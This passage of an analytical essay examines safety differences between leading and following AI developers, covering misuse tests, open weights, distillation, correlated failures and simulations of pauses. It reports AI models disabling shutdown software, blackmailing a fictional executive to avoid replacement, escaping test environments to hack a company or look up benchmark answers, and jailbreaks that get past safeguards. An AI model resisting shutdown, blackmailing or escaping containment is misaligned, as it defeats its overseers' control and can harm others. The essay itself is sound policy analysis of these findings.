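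CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement of the results that "American AI dominates". That is a good reason to examine CAISI's test design closely, but slanted wording can't explain a gap of 94 to 8.

Ten months later, Z.ai's results were much closer. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model and kept whichever worked best. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

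GLM-5.2's refusals were uneven. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused when they gave it 10 long tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. (CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct.)

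The comparison of refusals isn't quite like for like. The American models ran with all their public protections, including separate programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any screening that Z.ai might use on its service. This is a fair test of what somebody who downloads the model gets, but a weaker test of how carefully Z.ai trained it, because part of the gap comes from publishing the weights, which lets people run the model without that screening.

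The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 are even weaker evidence about which developers are more careful. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

In a September 2026 comparison by Anthropic staff, simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those of the protected Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the direction of the difference agrees with CAISI's results.

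All of these tests are about misuse. Fewer tests check whether a follower's model obeys the people running it, and their results are hard to interpret without a leader's model for comparison. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than its predecessors but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

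Leaders' models have also sabotaged shutdown programs. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This behavior therefore isn't specific to models from careless followers.

### Safety practices and published commitments

A developer's practices might reveal more than tests of one model. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta was fourth, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba. The experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company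 Mistral.

The four companies with the best safety grades are also the four whose best models scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's capability index in May 2026. So the more capable developers get better safety grades, as the race models predict.

The same pattern appears in safety frameworks, in which companies set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, and the experts told Mistral to publish a full one. They attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. A Chinese company's models may therefore get more checking than its lack of a framework suggests. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round of assessments that Chinese companies can sign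 up for, run by a Chinese state research institute.

Having a framework doesn't guarantee much either. The experts found nothing in xAI's framework that connects crossing a danger threshold to a deployment decision. No company got higher than a C- on preventing catastrophes from future systems.

It is hard to tell whether being behind causes the lower grades. Followers often have less money for safety staff, and grades based on documents favour companies that publish a lot of them. Money can't be the whole explanation, since xAI is very well funded and still fell from fourth place to seventh. A better test would follow the same company as it moved ahead or fell behind, but nobody seems to have done this. One of the seven experts, Robert Trager, also co-wrote two of the race models discussed above, so the grades and the theory aren't fully independent.

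The Index also reports that four leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause by themselves if their models become too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This resembles the worked example of the basic race, in which the threat from a close follower keeps the leader's precautions low. If followers caused the leaders to weaken their promises, comparing the two groups understates how much followers add to the danger.

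### Careful followers and careless leaders

The Index's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, and Moonshot isn't among the nine companies. It therefore misses two cases of followers holding back.

In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and publicly gave safety as its reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had done this before.

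Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed the model getting better at breaking into software during training. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later trial-and-error training. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights but kept the ordinary programming tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

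Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal. The model was given a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks, the released version on 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 on 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

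The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the score still rose by 48 points over Kimi K3's instead of 57, so only about a sixth of the improvement was lost. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so removing material at this stage couldn't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The skill also seems to come partly from programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

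Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing a freely available model that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, the removal may have worked. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, but the released version is worse. All these figures come from that test, which is private.

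The comparison with DeepSeek also shows how little one careful follower can achieve alone, since an attacker who wants the strongest free model for this purpose can use DeepSeek's. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the least restrained system determines everyone's danger, except that Moonshot didn't match its rival. Moonshot gave up a few points on a skill that few of its customers need, and a larger sacrifice would have tested its restraint better.

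Meanwhile, the leaders had serious accidents. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

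These incidents don't show that leaders are more careless, because leaders test their models more and outsiders may hear about a larger share of their accidents. But a leader's model is more capable and can do more harm when it gets out. So the developer with the best safety grade in the industry can still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe this year.

### Why open weights change the danger

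If a leader and a follower train equally capable models with the same care, but only the follower publishes its weights, the follower's model is easier to misuse.

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only while the developer controls access, so a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's tests, open models rarely refused requests anyway.

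A developer that controls access can also ban a user, repair a weakness the day somebody reports it, or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, which matters for accidents as well as misuse. If researchers discovered a year after release that an open model behaved dangerously in some rare situation, its developer could not switch it off and could only ask people to stop using it.

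Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may be a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for small language models. It was then far harder to teach these models the material than to teach it to models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use such information if someone included it in the prompt. Filtering is harder for hacking because the relevant knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

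Openness also has safety benefits. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own machines without Z.ai's help or permission, whereas outsiders can study a closed model's internals only if its developer lets them. Some safety research requires a model's weights, including some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. Hospitals or governments can run an open model without sending data to anyone, and no company can change it or take it away. Moonshot says open models also help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

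These benefits are substantial for today's models, and many of them accumulate over years. For a model that could help somebody kill millions of people, they would have to be weighed against a mistake nobody could undo. Outside scrutiny is most useful before the weights are public, when it can still change the decision to release them. Z.ai attempted this with a very short, two-week evaluation involving outside partners.

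### What an imitator inherits

A follower that trains on a leader's outputs gets a selection of the leader's behaviour. What it gets depends on which outputs it collects.

Distillation can't copy the leader's outer defences, because they are programs separate from the model. It can copy refusals if the collected answers include them, but a follower that wants programming and reasoning skills has little reason to collect them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 post on distillation that models copied in this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. GLM-5.2 has refused openly malicious requests, so a follower's model can still have some safeguards, whether the follower copied them or trained them itself.

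Flaws can also pass from one model to another. A model trained on another's answers learns the errors in them, and it may also pick up weaknesses that no single answer reveals. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed jailbreaks on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks succeeded up to 88 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 54 percent on GPT-4, but only 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the small models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers suggest that this may be why the attacks worked so well on OpenAI's models. If so, attackers can find weaknesses in a leading developer's model by studying models trained on its answers.

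In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

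Harmful traits spread the same way. The researchers took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code and had it write number sequences. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, while students trained on a normal model's numbers almost never did.

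The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the partly trained models that developers build on. For example, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. The researchers also prove that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher. This guarantee doesn't extend to a student with different starting weights, which helps to explain why the effect generally disappeared across base models.

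A Chinese company that distils Claude into its own base model is unlikely to pick up a hidden trait of Claude's, because the two models have different bases, though it can still copy anything visible in Claude's answers. Hidden traits are more likely to spread between followers who build on the same published model, because their models share a base. Anyone who steals a leader's weights also gets all of that model's hidden flaws.

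### Independent and common-cause failure

Inherited flaws affect the total risk because they make systems fail together. Two systems' failures are independent if the probability that one fails is the same whether or not the other does. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a flawed training method, makes both systems fail.

Take two systems that each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the risk of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If the failures always coincide, the risk is only 20 percent, because the second system never fails unless the first does. Most realistic cases are probably in between. With a failure chance p for each system and a correlation ρ (rho) between the failures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

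1 − (1 − p)² − ρp(1 − p).

After a leader has deployed safely, the chance that the follower's system still fails is p(1 − ρ), which is the more useful number.

| Correlation between failures | Chance that at least one system fails | Chance that the follower's fails after the leader's has worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 36% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 10% |
| 1 (always coincide) | 20% | 0% |

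Shared causes of failure lower the total risk here, because one safe system is then evidence that the next will be safe too, although they usually make a second system less useful as a backup. The reduction in risk grows with the number of developers. If five systems each have a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 67 percent if they fail independently and 20 percent if they always fail together.

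This reassurance mostly disappears if the follower is much less careful than the leader. Suppose the leader's risk is 5 percent and the follower's is 30 percent. The chance that at least one system fails is 33.5 percent if the failures are independent and 30 percent if they overlap as much as possible. Even with that overlap, the leader's success lowers the follower's risk only to about 26 percent, because most of the follower's failures have causes that the leader avoided. So if followers are much less careful, it matters less whether the systems share other flaws.

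The leader's success is also evidence of safety only if its system has faced situations that could make it fail. A system that has behaved well for three months under close supervision may not have faced them yet.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately built systems fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

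Language models have more in common than those students did. They learn from much of the same internet text, with similar methods, and sometimes from each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs were different.

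Random guessing is a rather low baseline, because a good exam question has one wrong answer that tempts almost everybody, people included. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than the models. Still, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, the systems closest to transformative AI will also make the most similar mistakes.

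None of this measures catastrophes, which would be much rarer than wrong exam answers and might require a long chain of events. Two models with nearly identical gaps in their knowledge of chemistry can have very different goals. Many possible causes are also outside the model, such as weak server security or executives who ignore a warning, and comparing test answers can't show how often these problems would occur at more than one company.

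Experiments on harmful behaviour are somewhat more relevant. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rates aren't a guide to normal use. But the five companies had trained their models separately, and all five models failed in the same way, with the model from DeepSeek, the follower, doing so no more often than the leaders' models.

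The escapes from test environments in 2026 also suggest a common cause. Models from OpenAI and Moonshot both got around barriers while trying to do well on a test, as one would expect if training rewards success and doesn't sufficiently punish breaking the rules. If that is the explanation, a fix that worked for one developer would probably help the others, provided they heard about it and chose to use it.

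Because leaders and followers share training methods, their risks of losing control of their systems are likely to be somewhat correlated. Misuse depends more on each developer's decisions about access and safeguards, and the largest measured differences between leaders and followers are in these decisions. A leader's safe deployment therefore provides some evidence about whether the shared methods work, but very little about who will download a follower's model.

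## A two-country simulation with and without risk from the follower

A leader and a follower can be dangerous at different times and to different degrees, and each may become safer by waiting. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates this month by month for two rival countries. It runs the same policies under first-arrival and independent closure, and comparing the results shows how much of the estimated risk comes from the follower continuing after the leader has succeeded.

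### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Capability runs from 0 at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1 at the end, when it surpasses top human scientists. At full speed, the leader uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and because better AI does research faster. With the same computing power, research at level 1 is ten times as fast as at level 0. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so a developer needs four times as much to double its research speed.

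Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects the present system and every later one. A year of research at the usual 5 percent adds 1.03 units to S, which multiplies the hazard at each later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

The hazard has two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the developer gains. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares them to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day spent high up is risky and so is each stretch climbed. In the simulation,

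hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. For a leader at full speed, H is 1.39, which gives a 75 percent risk, and three quarters of H comes from the last three months.

In this model, a developer that takes longer to make the same progress goes through the same steps but spends more months with dangerous systems in use, which adds risk. Delay lowers the overall risk only if the developer learns enough about safety in the meantime.

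### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

The follower starts six months behind and always runs at full speed. It advances through its own research and through diffusion. Its research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date, about what the follower could achieve with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap in capability each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

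Suppose the leader stops. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research (constant here, for simplicity) and δ (delta) the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap then shrinks at a speed of a + δG. If it was G₀ when the leader stopped, after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

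The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Until then the follower was keeping pace by moving at a speed of a + δG₀, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

When u is 3.9, this ratio is 2, and a six-month lag takes twelve months to close.

For example, suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month while it keeps pace with the leader. At a u of 3.9, about 0.8 of that monthly unit comes from diffusion and 0.2 from the follower's own research. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has covered 4.1 of the six units but slowed to 0.45 units a month, because there is less left to copy. The last 1.9 units take another six months.

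Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which guesses that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up. The formula therefore doesn't establish that a leader has twelve months. The simulation calculates how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two guesses to be consistent, which is 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag.

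A follower that relies on its own research catches up much sooner. In the full simulation, where research accelerates, a follower six months behind with no diffusion needs 6.0 months to catch up if its research is just fast enough to keep pace, and 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The large American companies have similar numbers of chips, so if the leading company paused alone, another would probably catch up in much less than twice the length of the lead.

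### The same policies under both closure rules

In the table, a country that pauses stops capability research and moves the computing power into safety research. A country that reaches level 1 ends all danger under first-arrival closure, but only its own under independent closure.

| Policy | Risk under first-arrival closure | Risk under independent closure |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
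| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A pause by the leader alone lowers the risk by 51 percentage points if the first success ends the danger, but by only 5 points if it doesn't.

When the leader pauses for 12 months, it finishes without a catastrophe in 71 cases out of 100, but both countries do so in only 6. The follower therefore causes a catastrophe in about 92 percent of the cases where the leader has succeeded. When both countries pause for 24 months, the figure is about 77 percent.

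The follower is this dangerous mainly because of Gan's assumptions about it. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed, and it copies most of its progress in capability but none of the leader's progress in safety. Diffusion also fades as the gap closes, so the follower covers the last stretch much more slowly than the leader did and spends more months at the levels where using a system is most dangerous.

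The leader's pause works well for the leader itself because it comes at the beginning, when a month of waiting adds almost no danger. The leader learns roughly 2.2 times as fast when it moves its research budget into safety, and twelve months of this cuts the hazard at every later level to about a ninth. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the leader makes up some of the lost time afterwards.

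### Why slowing only the leader can raise the risk

Gan also tests two other limits on the leader while the follower races. A risk ceiling makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly hazard would exceed a fixed level. An R&D-model lag makes the leader do research with AI that is some months old. These limits raise the risk when the follower is racing, although without a follower they would lower it from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively.

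| Limit on the leader | Risk under first-arrival closure | Part caused by the follower | Risk under independent closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability, 25% for safety | 67% | 64 points | 67% |

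The ceiling and the lag slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. While the leader slowly approaches level 1, the follower, which has far less safety knowledge, nearly catches up, and both countries then have highly dangerous systems in use. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while the systems are still weak.

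In the last two rows, the leader's best speed depends on the closure rule. If the first success ends the danger, the leader does better with 5 percent for capability research, because it finishes well before the follower becomes most dangerous. If the follower will continue anyway, the leader does better with 0.85 percent, the lowest share that keeps it ahead. Both closure rules then give 67 percent, because the two countries finish together after about 47 months. The follower has less to copy from a slow leader, so it also takes longer and learns more about safety in the meantime.

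Slowing diffusion lets the leader wait longer. Halving it, for example through better security, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Under first-arrival closure, this longer pause reduces the risk from 29 to 18 percent. Gan doesn't estimate what such security would cost or whether anyone could achieve it.

### A more careful follower

Under independent closure, the follower's safety research matters mainly when the leader slows down. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader falls from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower keeps its slower program but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. In a full-speed race, either change lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because neither country has had time to learn much.

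Gan's lowest risk figure under this closure rule is 35 percent. It occurs when the leader puts 7.7 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety, and the follower adopts half of what the leader learns. Without that adoption, the risk is 90 percent.

The figure of one half may be optimistic or pessimistic. Followers can read published safety research as easily as anything else, but applying it takes time and money, and the simulation doesn't model whether they would want to.

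### How long a joint pause can last

In a joint pause, both countries stop advancing and the gap between them stays the same. Their computing power still grows, so a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up faster the later it began, an effect Gan calls the agreement's clock. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

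To work out when an agreement would break down, Gan assigns each government a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the discovery is useful only if it comes within w months. The chance that a cheat escapes is e^(−mw). Cheating then gains nothing on average if

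e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Inspections cost each side 27 × m. Neither side will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. Together these limits require a w of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, and the agreement can no longer hold.

The 24-month joint pause in the first table is therefore about five months longer than these two governments would accept. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the limit to month 31.8. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, and verifying that it does, would extend it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

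The payoffs are invented, and they assume much less danger than the rest of the simulation. With the simulation's own risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The follower would know this, so the threat to resume wouldn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough. At the original inspection cost, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A very high risk gives both countries a strong reason to pause but makes cheating harder to punish.

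It is also unclear what the follower would gain by cheating. Even if the leader waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower advanced in secret, the leader would still reach level 1 first. The follower would benefit from cheating only if being temporarily ahead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use its advantage before either side finishes.

### Three companies and one prize

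*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, applies the same model of progress and danger to three AI companies. Each has a business to protect, and they compete for a commercial prize worth three times as much as one of those businesses. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any company's system destroys everything all three have at stake.

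When they race, the companies use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they followed the common rule that is best for them jointly, they would use 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk. Gan sets the decisiveness of the contest so that the race takes 18 months, while the 69 months is a result of the model.

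The gap comes from how much safety each company demands in return for a month's delay. Write N for the number of companies, r for the monthly cost of receiving money later (0.25 percent), κ (kappa) for decisiveness (0.075) and π for the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). A racing company accepts another month only if taking a month longer would cut a developer's total hazard H by at least

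Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

which is 0.0825 for three companies. Under a common rule the companies would accept the month for a cut of r, or 0.0025. Nr is larger than r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The other term is the reward for beating rivals, which disappears when everyone slows down together. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the companies would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 percent.

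One company can't reduce the risk much by itself. If it slows to 0.06 percent, as it would under the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves.

The race is faster and riskier with more companies. With two, it takes 27.7 months and carries a 53 percent risk, while with four or five it takes 14.6 months and carries an 81 percent risk. At that point the companies can't move more computing power into capability research without cutting safety or exceeding their total supply.

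### How dividing the danger affects the result

These figures depend on Gan's choice to give each of N companies one Nth of the hazard that a single developer would have at the same speed. Three companies at full speed therefore each have a 37 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 75 percent. If each had a single developer's full 75 percent risk, the combined risk would be 98 percent, about the same as for two racing countries under independent closure.

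The division also gives the companies less reason to be careful. If each company's system had the full hazard and everything else stayed the same, Gan's formulas imply that the companies would spend 3.1 percent of their computing power on capability research instead of 50 percent, and would take about 37 months. Each would have a 33 percent risk, and the total risk would be about 70 percent. The companies would be far more careful, but the world would be only slightly safer because all three systems would have the full hazard instead of a fraction of it.

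In Gan's alternative version, each company has a third of the single developer's hazard, regardless of the number of companies. The cut in hazard that a company requires to accept a month's delay is then largest with three companies, at 0.083, and falls to 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five. A fourth company therefore makes the others only slightly more willing to delay, and if all four went as fast as companies do when there are three, the risk would be 84 percent.

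If every company immediately publishes each finding about capability, all of them are followers with no lag. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company's research also speeds up everyone's systems, which makes it responsible for all the danger it adds. In the model, both reasons for racing disappear and the companies slow down to the pace of the common rule.

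Real publication is slower and less complete than in the simulation. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start and may keep its best ideas private. Gan also notes that foreign rivals can read the findings. The result also depends on counting the total hazard under publication as that of one developer, however many companies use the findings. If every company that read them built a system that could fail independently, publication would reduce the incentive to race but increase the number of dangerous systems.

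### Models with other sources of danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and a safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, where 1 is a company's maximum speed of development. The hazard depends only on how far the more capable company is above the threshold, so the follower's system adds nothing to it. The race has no finishing line, and the danger lasts as long as the leader stays above the threshold.

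Whether companies hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that start level at the threshold won't stay there. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. Between these limits, either racing or pacing can last. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

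When pacing works, a leader at the threshold lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than the threshold rises. This is safe in the model because a follower behind the leader is harmless. In Gan's simulation, by contrast, the risk ceiling is so dangerous because the follower catches up with a slow leader.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, the company can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. For moderate hazards, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. This matches Gan's result that the parties to an agreement need time to respond to cheating.

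*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. In Polborn's earlier model of rival systems, the danger is greatest with two developers, so even closely related models give different results for the effect of adding competitors.

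Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explained that the other firms are racing anyway, and a catastrophe would hurt a firm that stayed out just as much. Extra resources lower the risk only when there are fewer firms than this critical number, because firms then spend enough of the money on safety. The researchers are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm, since they find that a credible commitment to go slower makes its competitors slow down too and can leave all of them better off.

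### The assumptions behind the percentages

Gan's 75 percent baseline, like the lag and the catch-up time, is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan also tries a 25 percent baseline, which gives a full-speed race between the two countries a 28 percent risk under first-arrival closure. With this baseline, a common rule for the three companies lowers their risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. The results point in the same direction as before, but the amounts of risk involved are much smaller.

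The benefit of waiting depends on how productive safety research is. If developers learned nothing from it, slowing down would only add months of danger. Gan derives the research's productivity from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

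Pauses are less effective when the transition is slower. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk remaining after a 24-month joint pause rises from 7 to 26 percent, and the risk remaining after the best pause by the leader alone rises from 29 to 49 percent. Both results assume first-arrival closure.

In the simulations of risk, the follower races at the same effort whether the leader races, pauses or stays just ahead. A real government might relax if its rival paused, or might see a chance to win and cut its safety research further. The simulation also treats the two countries' failures as independent. If both use similar methods, the 92 percent risk from the follower after the leader succeeds is probably too high, even if the rest of the simulation is right.

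The assumption about completion has the opposite effect. Under Gan's parameters, a leader that reaches level 1 at full speed has a system with a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, which is a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in one month of use. At that moment the simulation sets the hazard to zero. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests this is because an AI of this ability, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. That may be true, but a drop to zero is a strong assumption. If the hazard fell by nine tenths instead, the leader's finished system would still have about a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

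Independent closure makes the same assumption for each country separately, so even the 99 percent figure for a race excludes any danger from systems that have reached level 1.

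## Whether earlier systems can protect against later ones

Under independent closure, Gan's simulation assigns the follower's system the same hazard whether or not the leader has already succeeded. But by the time a real follower built its system, people would already be using others of similar power. They could use them to find and repair weaknesses, build defences and check the follower's system for signs of trouble. If this worked well enough, the follower's system could go wrong without causing a catastrophe, and nobody would have to stop the follower by force.

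Milder versions of this argument are common in work on misuse. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) compares defensive AI to an immune system. Models that have learned what normal activity looks like, on a network or in orders for DNA, could contain an attack before people noticed it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, so societies should also work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Numbers may also help the defenders, for example if they have nine systems against one dangerous system of equal power.

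The argument assumes that defenders have enough time before the dangerous system arrives and that their defences keep up as attackers' AI improves. It also assumes that the people who run hospitals, power grids and widely used software adopt those defences, and that the protective systems can be trusted.

### The adaptation buffer

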